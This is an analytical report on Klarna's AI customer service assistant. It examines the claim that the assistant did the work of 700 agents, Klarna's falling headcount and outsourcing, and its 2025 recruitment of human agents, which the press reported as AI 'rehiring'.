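# Klarna's return to human customer service agents and its use in 2026 reports on AI rehiring

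## Klarna's staff and outsourced customer service before the chatbot

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company whose main product lets online shoppers buy now and pay later. In early 2024 it introduced a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's models and said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and was recruiting human agents again. By the autumn of 2026 Klarna had become a common example in press reports about employers who replace workers with AI and then want people back. How good an example it is depends partly on who answered its customers before the chatbot and why its own staff was already shrinking.

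### Buying now and paying later

When a shopper picks Klarna at an online checkout, Klarna pays the shop upfront and, according to the research firm Sacra, takes on the risk that the shopper never pays. The shopper then owes Klarna the money, either in one later sum or in instalments. Most of Klarna's income comes from the shops, which pay a fee because offering Klarna brings them more and larger orders. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* lists 22.0 billion Swedish kronor in commissions, mainly these fees, and 9.2 billion in interest income. According to Klarna's share prospectus, quoted by Renaissance Capital, 99% of its 2024 transactions were interest-free. The loans last about 40 days on average. At the end of 2025 Klarna had roughly 118 million active customers and 966,000 merchants in 26 countries.

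Because the shop sells the goods and Klarna holds the debt, simple requests can become confusing. A shopper who returns a pair of shoes to the shop still has a bill from Klarna, and wants to know whether to pay it before the refund comes through. Other customers want to check or move a payment date, report a parcel that never came, or ask about a purchase they did not make. Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna embraces AI, freezes hiring* lists order disputes among the tasks Klarna was already using ChatGPT for in late 2023.

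Some of these enquiries are much harder than others. An agent can look up a payment date in Klarna's records. For a dispute or suspected fraud, the agent has to weigh the shopper's version of events against the shop's, and the outcome may cost Klarna money, since the remedies in its complaints process include refunds and write-offs.

### Who answers the customers

"Klarna does not employ customer service agents ourselves," Siemiatkowski told CBS News in *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, soon after the AI assistant launched. Klarna buys the service from large contractors. He said it needed 3,000 of these outsourced agents on average before the assistant and a little more than 2,000 afterwards. The 3,000 is a round number from an interview, but it comes from Klarna's CEO. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* gives a consistent figure of "few thousand human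 agents", though that probably comes from Siemiatkowski too.

Klarna's annual report excludes outsourced customer service workers from the company's own workforce. Klarna still reviews the contractors' performance figures every week, visits each site at least once a year and surveys the agents anonymously. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that an AI "co-pilot" was already helping human agents before the chatbot.

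Klarna's own employees and its outsourced customer service agents are separate groups. Klarna's "agent equivalent" figure is an estimate of how many full-time agents it would need for the work its AI assistant does, not a headcount, and it changes with the workload. About a year after the assistant's launch, Siemiatkowski put the figure at about 800, up from 700, for 1.3 million enquiries a month, according to OODA Loop.

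Klarna's headcount, its vendors' staffing and the AI assistant's work measured in agent equivalents do not always change together. On 23 October 2023 Klarna's US company notified state and local officials that it was handing several functions in Columbus, Ohio, to an outside vendor, including customer service, fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering checks. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Notice for Klarna, Inc* (Town, 2023) listed 102 employees who would lose their Klarna jobs from about 23 December, and Klarna expected the vendor to offer them work. If all of them accepted, Klarna's headcount fell by 102 while the same people did the same work for a contractor. Agent equivalents were zero because the assistant was not yet live. If the assistant later took over half of their chats, the vendor would need fewer agents, but Klarna's headcount would not change. In a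 busy month the assistant would handle more chats, and agent equivalents would rise without anybody losing a job.

The notice also shows that Klarna employed customer service staff in the United States until the last days of 2023, so what Siemiatkowski told CBS News had been true for only a few months.

The mix-up still appeared in August 2026, in the headline *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"; Chum, 2026). The 700 were agent equivalents, and the people who had less work as a result were employed by other companies. According to Siemiatkowski in Customer Experience Dive, Klarna laid nobody off but stopped using some outsourced agents. Because those agents were not Klarna employees, the company's headcount does not show what happened to them afterwards.

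### The layoffs of 2022

Klarna did once cut about 700 of its own employees, which makes the confusion worse. On 23 May 2022, Siemiatkowski announced layoffs in a pre-recorded video without saying how many people would go. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside the Layoffs at Klarna*, which draws on conversations with more than 30 current and former employees, reports that most staff learned that Klarna was cutting 10% of its workforce from a TechCrunch article published during the call. A spokesperson, Filippa Bolz, said Klarna had 7,000 employees, and Payments Dive calculated the 700 from that. According to Sifted, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had fired no one in Sweden and had instead offered severance pay and voluntary redundancy there.

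Klarna blamed the layoffs on rising prices, the war in Ukraine and a change in consumer sentiment, and warned of a "likely recession", according to BBC's *Klarna to cut 10% of staff as it warns of recession*. AI played no part in the layoffs, which came six months before ChatGPT was released. Klarna had also been growing fast and losing money. Its average staff rose from 4,789 full-time equivalents in 2021 to 6,011 in 2022, despite the mid-year layoffs, and its net loss for 2022 was 10.4 billion kronor.

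Siemiatkowski later told CBS News that the cuts came to around 800 people, that none of them were customer service agents, and that people had conflated two separate things. The point about agents rests on his word. Bolz did not comment at the time on which kinds of workers would go, and Klarna still had customer service staff of its own in Columbus the following year. (By an unlucky coincidence the later figures match as well: 700 or 800 people laid off in 2022, and 700 or 800 agent equivalents after 2024.)

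### The hiring freeze and attrition

Klarna made its next reduction differently, by freezing hiring. The Next Web's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI 'productivity gains'* (2023) reported on 4 December that Siemiatkowski had told the Telegraph, "We're not currently hiring at all, apart from engineers." He said that tools like ChatGPT meant Klarna needed fewer people to do the same work.

EMARKETER dates the hiring freeze to December 2023, when it became public. October is the better starting month, because Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that the company "stopped recruiting in October". A year later he told Bloomberg that hiring had stopped about a year before, which fits either month. heise's *Because of AI* restated this as a claim that Klarna had hired no one for a year, omitting the exemption for engineers.

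A hiring freeze shrinks a company through attrition, because the employer does not replace people who leave or retire. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*, reported that Klarna was leaving most vacancies open and had no plans for layoffs. The company also denied withholding promotions or pay rises to encourage people to leave. Windows Central put the resulting fall in staff at 20% a year. At that rate, a staff of 5,000 would fall to 2,560 after three years.

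Klarna's own figures for 2025 are close to this. Of 3,367 employees at the start of the year, 740 left, or 22%. That would leave 2,627, but Klarna ended the year with 2,795, so it must have hired about 170 people. The same annual report also gives 3,422 employees for the end of 2024, which would put the number of hires nearer 110.

The "no layoffs" claim also needs a qualification. When The Next Web reported in December 2023 that Klarna was not planning any, the Ohio notice was six weeks old and 102 employees were less than three weeks from losing their Klarna jobs. They were losing them to outsourcing, not attrition, though most may have moved straight to the vendor.

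### Which headcount to start from

Siemiatkowski and the press have given different starting figures for the decline in Klarna's headcount. After the company listed its shares in September 2025, he told Bloomberg Television that headcount had fallen from 7,400 to about 3,000, according to HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*. A few months earlier, he had given a starting figure of about 5,000, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*. Banking Dive used 5,527, a figure from the papers Klarna filed for the listing. Most of the difference is due to the dates and definitions used.

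| Headcount | Date | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,400 | No date given | No definition given | HRreview |
| 7,000 | May 2022, at the layoffs | Employees, rounded | Payments Dive |
| 6,011 | Average over 2022 | Full-time equivalents | Klarna |
| 5,527 | End of 2022 | Full-time employees | Banking Dive |
| 4,972 | Average over 2023 | Full-time equivalents | Klarna |
| 4,352 | End of 2023 | Full-time employees | Banking Dive |
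| 3,422 | End of 2024 | Full-time employees | Banking Dive |
| 3,149 | End of 2025 | Employees and consultants | Klarna |
| 2,795 | End of 2025 | Employees without consultants | Klarna |

The 7,000 and 5,527 figures are consistent, because the layoffs and seven more months of departures came between them. The 7,400 figure most likely describes the peak just before the layoffs, since Klarna's staff was well below that by the end of 2022. It may include consultants, who added 419 people to Klarna's total at the end of 2024. The 4,352 employees at the end of 2023 and the 3,000 outsourced agents also add up to almost 7,400, but probably by chance, because Klarna does not count outsourced agents in its headcount. The 5,000 figure is close to the average for 2023, the year the freeze began.

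The percentage decline in Klarna's staff depends heavily on the starting figure. Staff fell 59% from 7,400 to 3,000, 49% from 5,527 to 2,795 at the end of 2025, and 36% from 4,352 to the same 2,795. If the 7,400 figure does date from early 2022, HRreview's headline cannot be right, because the decline then includes the May 2022 layoffs. Some published figures are simple errors. RetailWire's *Klarna Froze Hiring Nearly a Year Ago Thanks to AI* (2024) says Klarna lost about 3,500 workers, when its staff had fallen to about 3,500.

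The end of 2023 is the fairest starting point for judging what AI did to Klarna's own staff. Klarna lost 1,175 full-time employees during that year, but the freeze covered only its last months and the AI assistant was not yet live. A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that AI did not directly explain the year's fall. The company was less careful in its March 2025 listing papers, where it attributed the drop over both 2023 and 2024 to a decision to cut headcount and to "leveraging AI in our business". None of these figures includes outsourced agents, so they show very little about the people who answer Klarna's customers.

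### What "rehiring" can mean

In the narrowest sense, rehiring means that an employer takes back someone it let go. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that only about 5.3% of laid-off employees return to their former employer, according to the workforce data firm Visier.

In a looser sense, rehiring means filling the same post again, with any applicant. According to HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire*, the research firm Gartner forecast this kind of rehiring, predicting that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will hire people for similar functions, possibly under other job titles.

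An employer may also hire new people on new terms. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester, another research firm, expects companies to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs, using workers who are offshore or on lower pay. Klarna's recruiting from 2025 is closest to this kind of rehiring. Siemiatkowski compared the new work to driving for Uber for a while. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* noted that employing such agents directly would move work in-house that Klarna had been buying from contractors. Klarna could hardly rehire its outsourced agents in the narrow sense, because it had never employed them.

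The 2026 reports use two terms that differ in who is hired. SHL, an assessment company, introduced "AI rebounding" with a survey in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) defines it as an employer replacing a worker with AI and then asking that same worker to return. "AI boomerang" is a looser press term for any company that cuts jobs because of AI and then hires people for the same or similar work. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) gives Klarna and Ford as its examples.

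## February 2024: the claim that AI did the work of 700 agents

On 27 February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant, which had been live worldwide for a month, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In that month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. According to the full press release in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant was available 24 hours a day in 23 markets and more than 35 languages, and customers could still choose a human agent.

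The press release gave no method for any of these figures. *Klarna*, a customer story on OpenAI's website, repeats them almost word for word, and OpenAI supplied the model, so the story is not an independent check. Siemiatkowski later explained two of them, the 700 agents and the $40 million, to CBS News.

| Launch figure | Basis Klarna gave |
| --- | --- |
| 2.3 million conversations in a month | None, and no definition of a conversation |
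| Two thirds of customer service chats | None; the share covers chats only |
| Work of 700 full-time agents | Fewer outsourced agents needed: 3,000 before, a little over 2,000 after |
| Satisfaction on par with human agents | None |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | None |
| Under 2 minutes, down from 11 | None at launch; Siemiatkowski later blamed the long times on agents running several chats at once |
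| $40 million more profit in 2024 | Budgeted spending on contractors minus expected spending |

The missing methods matter most for the comparisons with human agents, because the assistant and the agents probably handled different cases. In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast interview, Siemiatkowski said that about 30% of customers did not use the assistant, most often because they typed "Agent" as soon as the chat opened. He also said the assistant did not yet resolve many complex queries well. If the harder cases went to people, equal satisfaction scores are weaker evidence of the assistant's quality than they seem. The 25% drop in repeat inquiries would avoid this problem if Klarna had compared all its chats before and after the launch, but the press release doesn't make clear whether it did.

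### How the assistant handles a case

The assistant grew out of a tool for Klarna's human staff. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that one team began experimenting with disputes, in which Klarna has to act as a "small mini court" between customer and shop. Within two months the team had a co-pilot that collected evidence and helped staff decide. About two months later, the team had cleared a backlog that had always existed and was asking for more cases. AI was already saving some time elsewhere. City A.M.'s *Klarna closes losses and touches monthly profit as cost-cutting drive bears fruit* reported Klarna's estimate that AI saved 19 seconds per customer interaction, or more than 60,000 hours a year.

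Klarna then let the software answer customers by itself. Klarna had a rule that customers must always know whether they are talking to AI, but during testing a bug hid this in a few thousand conversations. Klarna read the transcripts and concluded that the AI was doing a good job. This accidental blind test was potentially better evidence than the launch figures, but Siemiatkowski gave no scores from it. He put the cost of building the assistant at $2 million to $3 million, according to Ben's Bites, a newsletter about AI.

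Siemiatkowski told Sequoia that he felt "a bit cagey" about the design, which he considered a competitive advantage. The main steps are still fairly clear from his remarks, from an account by the software supplier LangChain, and from The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* (2024), a software engineer's report on trying the assistant in its first weeks.

1. The customer opens a chat, either with a general question or about a particular purchase. Customers who ask for a human agent at this point can have one.
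2. The software works out what kind of request it is and routes it to the part of the system that deals with, say, payments or refunds. It also chooses instructions for the model to suit the situation. LangChain's *How Klarna's AI assistant redefined customer support at scale* (2025) credits this design with faster answers and lower running costs.
3. The system looks up the relevant passages in Klarna's help pages and manuals and passes them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For a question about a purchase, the system also supplies the price, the shop and the date.
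4. OpenAI's model writes a reply from this material in the customer's language. In the Pragmatic Engineer test, replies came within 20 seconds and either repeated Klarna's documentation or summarised it, with the order details worked in.
5. If the request is too complicated or off limits, the assistant makes a handover to a human agent. The Pragmatic Engineer found that questions unrelated to shopping led to a quick handover, and suspected that Klarna had listed forbidden topics in the model's standing instructions.

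The lookup in step 3 is necessary because the model does not contain Klarna's rules. Siemiatkowski compared it to an employee who arrives every morning having forgotten everything about the company. If a shopper has returned a pair of shoes and asks whether to pay the bill, the model needs the rule on returns and the details of that order. When a conversation does not produce a satisfactory reply, Klarna writes the missing material and adds it to the collection, according to Ben's Bites.

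It is less clear how often the assistant did more than answer questions. Klarna's press release says it could manage refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes. But in The Pragmatic Engineer's test, the assistant passed anything more complex than basic order information to a human. So in the first month, "handling" a refund may often have meant explaining how refunds work. An explanation can still be enough for a customer who only wanted to know when the money would arrive.

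LangChain's account describes a later version of the assistant. It dates from February 2025 and covers results from the previous nine months, so Klarna may not have been using LangChain's tools at launch. One of them, LangSmith, records each step the assistant takes, which lets engineers find where an answer went wrong, and Klarna also used language models to grade the answers. LangChain, which sells these tools, reports that resolution times fell by 80% and that Klarna automated about 70% of repetitive support tasks. Its total of 2.5 million conversations "to date" must be wrong, because Klarna had reported 2.3 million in the first month alone. (The same article gives 2.5 million as the number of daily transactions, which may be where the figure came from.)

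Klarna also had to improve its manuals. Siemiatkowski admitted that some of the instructions for human agents had been poor and that managers had paid too little attention to those instructions. Sequoia Capital's *Better Agents Need Better Documentation* describes a shared store of company knowledge that both human agents and the AI now use. Some of the drop in repeat inquiries could therefore be due to better manuals, which Klarna could have written without a chatbot.

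### Checking the 700

This report's calculations assume that a full-time agent works 160 hours a month. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 422,000 hours, or the monthly work of about 2,600 agents. That is nearly four times Klarna's figure of 700. It is also most of the 3,000 outsourced agents Klarna said it had been using, who also had to answer the remaining third of the chats.

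The most likely explanation is that 11 minutes was how long a chat lasted, not how long an agent worked on it. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that agents often have several chats open at once, so each customer waits while the agent answers someone else. He recalled doing the same when he tried the job. In that interview he gave the average as 14 minutes, not 11. At 14 minutes, the same conversations would require about 3,350 agents if each handled one chat at a time, more than Klarna had in total.

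At 160 hours a month each, 700 agents would work 112,000 hours, or 2.9 minutes per conversation. An agent would need to handle almost four chats at once for each to last 11 minutes, and almost five for each to last 14. That seems feasible when most customers are slow to type. Handling chats at the same time also means that much of the drop from 11 minutes to 2 came from shorter waits, which customers will have liked but which saved Klarna little labour. Siemiatkowski called the instant reply the assistant's biggest advantage.

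Klarna may also have counted conversations that took hardly any work, such as those that customers abandoned or that ended in a quick handover. The later figure of about 800 agent equivalents for 1.3 million enquiries a month comes to 5.9 minutes per enquiry, twice the earlier figure. Either the assistant had taken on harder cases by then or Klarna had changed what it counted.

Siemiatkowski based his explanation to CBS News on how many agents Klarna needed, not on chat times. By that measure, the assistant handled two thirds of the chats but would have done only 23% of the agents' work (700 out of 3,000). The gap is plausible if the remaining chats were the long ones and the agents had other duties. *Klarna, AI and the Teleperformance share price. A festival of fake news* (2024), from the French call-centre magazine En-Contact, found that people still answered Klarna's telephone line after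 a wait of several minutes, so the assistant's share of chats was not its share of all customer service.

The Pragmatic Engineer interpreted the 700 differently, as the number of agents the assistant replaces at any given moment. With three eight-hour shifts a day, that would be 2,100 jobs. This is close to two thirds of 3,000 agents, and it would make the $40 million saving about $19,000 per agent. These figures are consistent with each other, but they would leave Klarna needing only 900 agents, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News it still needed a little more than 2,000. His figure is better evidence because he was describing what Klarna bought.

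Dividing $40 million by 700 gives about $57,000 per agent equivalent. This looks high for an outsourced agent, though a contractor's bill also has to cover supervisors, offices and profit. The figure is consistent with Klarna's accounts, since 3,000 agents at $57,000 each would cost $171 million a year, and Klarna spent $240 million on customer service and operations in 2023. The $40 million was also a difference from a budget, and Klarna was growing, so it may have budgeted for extra agents in 2024 that it never used. In that case, the $40 million covers more than 700 agents and the cost of each is lower.

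The AI's running costs hardly change the result. Ben's Bites quotes estimates by people on X that the messages in 2.3 million conversations would cost $80,000 to $120,000, or $1 million to $1.4 million a year. Over a full year at the launch volume, a $40 million saving is about $1.45 per conversation.

### The fall in call-centre shares

Shares in companies that supply human agents fell after the announcement. On 28 February, the next day, the French call-centre company Teleperformance fell by as much as 29.3%, to its lowest level since December 2016. Two traders and an analyst linked the drop to Klarna's statement, Reuters reported (Masoni, Hamel and Turpin, 2024). By mid-afternoon the shares were down 19%. En-Contact reported a 14% fall, which may be the closing figure, and an 11% drop at Concentrix + Webhelp, another large call-centre group.

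Lost work from Klarna cannot explain a fall of this size. In a post on X that The Pragmatic Engineer quotes, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's contractors employed 200,000 people and that the agents would simply work for other clients in the short term. Seven hundred agents are 0.35% of that total. Investors were presumably worried that those other clients would soon buy chatbots too. Masoni and colleagues noted that Teleperformance had predicted in early 2023 that it would automate 20% to 30% of its activities within three years, but had then lowered expectations because clients showed limited interest, whereas Klarna was showing a great deal.

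Teleperformance replied that its current business did not justify such negative conclusions and that it already used AI in its own services. Its shares fell further in the following months and had not recovered by December 2024, according to heise. In a leaflet dated 13 May 2024, the union branch CGT Teleperformance France (2024) said Klarna's assistant could replace 700 customer advisers around the clock and presented it as one of several threats to Teleperformance workers' jobs. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet lost a job because of the assistant.

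Some of the early coverage was more sceptical. The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024) cited the similar-sized layoffs of 2022 as a reason for doubt. En-Contact went further, arguing that the partnership with OpenAI was only ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot for companies' own staff. That was wrong, since customers were already using the assistant. The magazine made a better argument when it predicted that companies would not replace well-trained agents on anything like this scale within a few years.

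### From customer service to every job

At the launch, Klarna's claims were mostly about customer service. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the assistant had no short-term implications for Klarna's employees, and he said in the Sequoia interview that there was "no chance" of human agents disappearing any time soon. He expected that some customers would always prefer a person. Over the following year, he extended his claims to Klarna's own staff and eventually to all work.

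By August 2024, the wording had begun to shift from agents, the term used in February, to employees. In a letter to shareholders that Finextra quotes, Siemiatkowski wrote that the assistant "performs the work of 700 employees". The change is small, but the letter appeared with results in which Klarna also discussed its shrinking staff, and a reader could easily connect the claim to the falling headcount.

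Siemiatkowski told Reuters that month that Klarna had gone from about 5,000 positions to 3,800 in a year, almost entirely through attrition, and that the number could eventually fall to 2,000. Mukherjee reported in *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* that he gave no timeframe. Hogg quotes a similar answer to the Financial Times, in which Klarna spoke "directionally about 2,000" and did not want to set a deadline. The target covered Klarna's own employees, not its outsourced agents.

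Klarna (2024) cited a 73% rise in revenue per employee in a year, from 4.0 million to 7.0 million kronor, as evidence that AI was making its staff more efficient. Revenue grew by 27% in the first half of the year, and the number of positions fell by 24%, from 5,000 to 3,800. These changes alone would raise revenue per employee by about 67%, whatever caused them. AI may have allowed Klarna to manage with fewer people, but this cannot be determined from the ratio. Hogg suggested that AI's contribution might be overstated, since interest rates were falling and many technology companies were reporting the same kind of increase after cutting staff they had over-hired during the pandemic.

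Late in 2024, an AI-generated version of Siemiatkowski presented Klarna's results on video. Bloomberg's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024) reports that he said he had done it to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Klarna had already been making videos of this kind for its marketing, and in the Sequoia interview Siemiatkowski described plans to send some to more than 1,000 of its largest merchants. The video did not prove his claim, because a chief executive's job includes not only presenting results but also making decisions such as whether to stop hiring.

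In the same Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski credited AI with the work of hundreds of staff across the company, but said that only about 200 people used it for their core work. He promised employees a share of the gains through faster pay rises, and said that they were "rallying" to use AI as a result. Klarna was more restrained about jobs in general in its March 2025 listing papers, but still wrote, "We expect the number of employees to continue to decrease in future periods," according to Banking Dive.

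### Savings or promotion

Klarna stated in its listing papers that the assistant, by then doing the work of more than 800 agents, had "delivered $39 million of cost savings in 2024", according to The Information. Klarna had predicted almost the same amount, $40 million, at launch. It calculated both numbers itself, and if it measured the savings against the same budget, the match mainly shows that spending went to plan. The $39 million still deserves more trust than the original forecast, because false statements in a securities filing carry legal risks that those in a press release do not.

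Klarna's total spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, noted that spending fell more in the year before the assistant ($47 million) than in the year after it ($37 million), and concluded that generative AI might have contributed less than people thought. This is a good reason not to credit AI with the whole decline since 2022, but it does not count against the $39 million figure. The layoffs of 2022 and the attrition that followed can explain much of the first fall, and Klarna could not count on similar savings every year. If the $39 million figure is right, the assistant accounts for roughly all of the second fall, and without it costs would have stayed about level while the business grew.

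Accounts from inside Klarna also suggest that the effort was more than publicity. In December 2023, before the launch, an anonymous former employee told Ben's Bites that Klarna was betting on AI to reduce its headcount drastically, and that managers told teams who lost a member to work out how AI could fill the gap. Engineers at Klarna similarly told The Pragmatic Engineer of a top-down order to use AI wherever possible.

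The Pragmatic Engineer argued that Klarna's assistant mostly replaced first-level support, the staff who answer simple and frequent questions, and that other companies had automated this work long before. A software engineer who worked at Citibank around 2008 described a project there that automated 95% of telephone support requests over two years and closed a call centre of 7,000 people in Mexico, which Citibank did not boast about. On this view, Klarna had been slow to cut an unnecessary cost and could have saved much of the money without a language model.

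The $39 million saving was also small for a company of Klarna's size, at 1.3% of its $2.9 billion in expenses for 2024. The Information found three other AI savings in the filing: $4.8 million in engineering over the year and two of about $2.5 million each in marketing during the first quarter. It called the savings "pitifully small". Klarna's net profit for the year was only $21 million, so it might have made a loss without the assistant. But the sale of Klarna Checkout, its payment service for online shops, contributed a gain of $171 million, more than four times the assistant's saving.

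The case that the claim was promotional rests largely on its timing. Klarna's valuation fell from $45.6 billion at its 2021 fundraising to $6.7 billion a year later, after a slump in technology shares that Daly (2024) attributed to the war in Ukraine and rising interest rates. By May 2023 Klarna was calling itself an "AI-powered" payments network, months before it had a customer service chatbot. When it announced that its AI did the work of 700 agents, it was reportedly talking to banks about a listing that would value it at $20 billion, according to *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024), though Siemiatkowski had said that month that a listing was probably a few years away. Klarna filed confidentially for a US listing in November 2024. It filed publicly on 14 March 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *E-commerce payment plans provider Klarna Group files for an estimated $1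 billion* (2025).

Within a week of the February announcement, En-Contact called it a communications operation ahead of a flotation. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that he had published the figures to make politicians aware that AI was already changing the need for workers, and the press release contains a similar appeal. Klarna could have had both motives. OpenAI and Sequoia also stood to gain from the publicity. The press release quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, praising Klarna. Sequoia, which interviewed Siemiatkowski about the assistant, held shares in Klarna and OpenAI.

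The evidence suggests that Klarna both saved money with AI and used AI to promote itself. In *Klarna's AI Savings*, Wayt described the company's talk about AI as part of a rebrand before a possible listing, but also found some evidence in its 2024 accounts that AI was making a difference. The promotion is clearest where Klarna's claims went beyond its evidence. By the end of 2024, Siemiatkowski was making predictions about all jobs, but Klarna's largest measured saving from AI still came from a chatbot that handled the easier part of its customer service.

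## May 2025: Klarna recruits human agents again

On 8 May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting human customer service agents again. He said the company had given too much weight to cost, and the result was "lower quality". Many outlets concluded that the AI assistant had failed, which Klarna denied over the next few weeks. The recruitment was a pilot, and only two agents had started so far.

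### The Bloomberg interview

Siemiatkowski gave the interview at Klarna's headquarters in Stockholm, a month after the company paused its plans for a US listing. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reprints the first version in full. The best-known line, that his cost-cutting had "gone too far", is the reporter's summary, not a quotation. Siemiatkowski may have said something close to it, but the words the reporter quoted are milder.

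| Subject | Siemiatkowski's quoted words | The reporter's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this" | His pursuit of cost-cutting "has gone too far" |
| Result | "what you end up having is lower quality" | The strategy "isn't the right fit any more" |
| Remedy | "investing in the quality of the human support" | "a rare recruitment drive" |
| Reaching a person | "there will be always a human if you want" | Customers will always have that option |
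| The AI assistant | Nothing on how well it works | Klarna "remains enthusiastic about AI" |

Bloomberg revised the article the same day. The new version, *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), opens by saying that cost-cutting "in customer service" had gone too far. The added phrase matters because Siemiatkowski still wanted Klarna's own staff to shrink. He expected continued attrition of 20% a year to reduce the workforce from 3,000 to about 2,500, and he thought it "very likely" that the pace would pick up within 12 months. The revised headline is harder to defend, since he had said nothing about slowing job cuts.

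Other outlets soon presented the reporter's summary as an admission by Siemiatkowski about AI. Finextra wrote that he "concedes" that the strategy of using AI to reduce the workforce had gone too far. The trade publication Customer Experience Dive wrote that he acknowledged Klarna had gone too far "in the wrong direction with AI". Neither quoted him saying so. Finextra's article exists in two versions. In one, Klarna is "rowing back", and in the other, Klarna says it is "evolving" its strategy. The second wording is close to what Klarna spokesperson Clare Nordstrom told Customer Experience Dive, so Klarna may have asked for the change.

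The promise that customers could speak to a human was not new either. Siemiatkowski had told CBS News in 2024 that people should still have that option. *After AI offensive*, from heise online, pointed out that the contractors' agents had been answering customers all along. Siemiatkowski wanted to change who those agents were.

### What "lower quality" referred to

Siemiatkowski didn't explain what he meant by organising "this", or what the quality was lower than. "This" could have meant the AI assistant, the human support that Klarna bought from contractors, or the way the two worked together.

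Most reports assumed that he meant the assistant. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, understood him to mean that chatbots are cheaper than people but not as good at some jobs. This reading is natural, because the interview is largely about AI and the remark comes straight after a passage on the hiring freeze and the 700 agents, but it is hard to reconcile with Klarna's own figures. CX Today noted that Klarna had previously reported steady satisfaction scores and much shorter resolution times, and wondered whether these had since got worse.

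Klarna's response doesn't settle that. Nordstrom said that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Both figures match the February 2024 announcement (the 82% is the drop from 11 minutes to 2). Klarna was probably repeating the old results, though it may have got identical ones 15 months later.

The interview suggests that Siemiatkowski's remark was more about the contractors. Just before it, the reporter says that Klarna had outsourced more of its operations when money was short. Siemiatkowski's next quoted sentence is about the quality of human support, and he wanted to replace outsourced agents. He didn't propose taking any work away from the assistant.

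He was more explicit on a podcast later that month. *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reports him saying that customer service had long relied on outsourced agents who had "limited product knowledge" and "followed rigid templates". Klarna now wanted skilled agents who understood and loved its product. These remarks deserve some caution because he made them after a week of bad headlines. Klarna still hoped to list its shares and had made AI a large part of its pitch to investors, so blaming the contractors was much more convenient than blaming the AI assistant.

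On 14 February, 12 weeks before the interview, Klarna was already advertising for accomplished people who could handle technical and financial questions by phone, chat and email (*Freelance Operations Consultant*, 2025). That month Siemiatkowski also wrote on X that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans!", as CX Today reported. So Klarna wanted better human agents well before the headlines appeared and it had to defend itself. This fits the idea that the contractors were the weak point, though Klarna might have wanted the same people if the AI assistant was leaving too many hard cases unsolved.

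In February 2026, Siemiatkowski described the problem more broadly on another podcast, saying, "Internally, we've focused too much on cost" (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). He may have meant the decision to automate as well as the choice of contractors.

He most likely meant that Klarna had organised its customer service too cheaply overall and that the human part had suffered most. The popular version, in which he admitted that the assistant was giving customers poor answers, has much less support.

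### "Very much still AI-first"

Klarna issued its first correction within a day, when a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left. The only exception was freelance customer service agents, whom Klarna was hiring for what the spokesperson called its outsourcing division. Ivanova added the comment to the article, but the headline still said that Klarna had flipped.

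On 16 May Siemiatkowski told Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology that the headlines were wrong and that the assistant was getting more work, not less. Unlike at launch, it could explain to customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service. He said it was "eating up into level-two support", the harder cases that front-line agents pass to more experienced colleagues. Klarna was hiring people for demanding conversations that it had previously outsourced.

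So Klarna planned to move work away from its outsourced agents. The assistant would take more of their simple cases, and the new freelancers would take the difficult ones. These two changes are compatible, but "Klarna brings back humans" describes the plan poorly.

Siemiatkowski admitted to Kantrowitz that he tended to be early with his predictions. He put himself in the "Elon Musk box" of people who say something will happen in three months when it will probably take three years. He had made the same comparison to Bloomberg a week earlier, just before saying that Klarna's staff would probably start to shrink faster within a year.

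In a thread on X on 30 May, quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*, Siemiatkowski described the plan as an "always human" initiative. He said it gave more of Klarna's employees time to deal with difficult problems and complaints, and made the company less dependent on outsourcing. Asked where Klarna was hiring more people because of AI, he answered, "Sales and 'always human', everything customer facing."

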